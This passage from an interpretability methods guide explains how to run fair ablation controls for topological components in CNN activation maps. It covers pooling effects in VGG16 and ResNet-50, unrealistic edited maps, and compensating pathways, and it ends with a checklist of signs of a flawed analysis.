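```

Both edits lower a single cell by 5. The first removes the smaller component, while the control keeps both components, with lifetimes of 9 and 5. If removing the component lowers the correct class's score more than the control does across many photographs, the component has an effect that the size of the change doesn't explain. The permutation test for pairs works here too, with the two edits of each photograph as a pair.

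The next layer may make this comparison unfair. If max pooling follows and keeps the higher value from each pair of neighbouring cells, the original row becomes 9, 9, 5. Removing the component gives 9, 9, 0, but the control still gives 9, 9, 5, so its change never reaches the rest of the network. VGG16 has max pooling after its fourth block, so in the illustration the researcher should match the two edits after pooling.

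The opposite problem arises in the last maps of ResNet-50, because the network averages each map into a single number before the final classification. Both edits lower that average by the same amount, so they have the same effect on the output. The number of components in one of these maps can affect the output only through the map's average.

Edited maps may also be unlike any that the network produces by itself. Bleher makes this objection to setting activations to zero, which he says disturbs the coordination between neurons. His alternative is to change the input gradually so that the chosen neurons become less active, and let the network compute the rest. To test a component this way, one could adjust the photograph until the peak fades. The resulting maps would be more realistic but harder to interpret, because other channels would change as well.

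A network may still use a component even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which other pathways compensate for the removed part. For example, several channels might respond to the same wheel, so researchers may need to edit them all at once.

### Signs of a failed analysis

Some problems are visible in a paper's methods or results:

- The evidence is a few striking maps, and the paper does not say how many maps the researchers looked through.
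- The sample size is the number of maps, although they come from a few hundred photographs or a single trained network.
- The only control is a map with shuffled cells, which almost any smooth map would beat.
- The trained and untrained networks have different activation scales, but the lifetime cut-off is the same raw number for both.
- A p-value is exactly 0, or lower than the number of permutations allows.
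- The result changes sign with a slightly different cut-off, or appears in only one of the two constructions.
- The paper gives no results for mean activation or the number of local maxima.
- Removing a component changes the output, but nobody tried an equal change elsewhere in the map.
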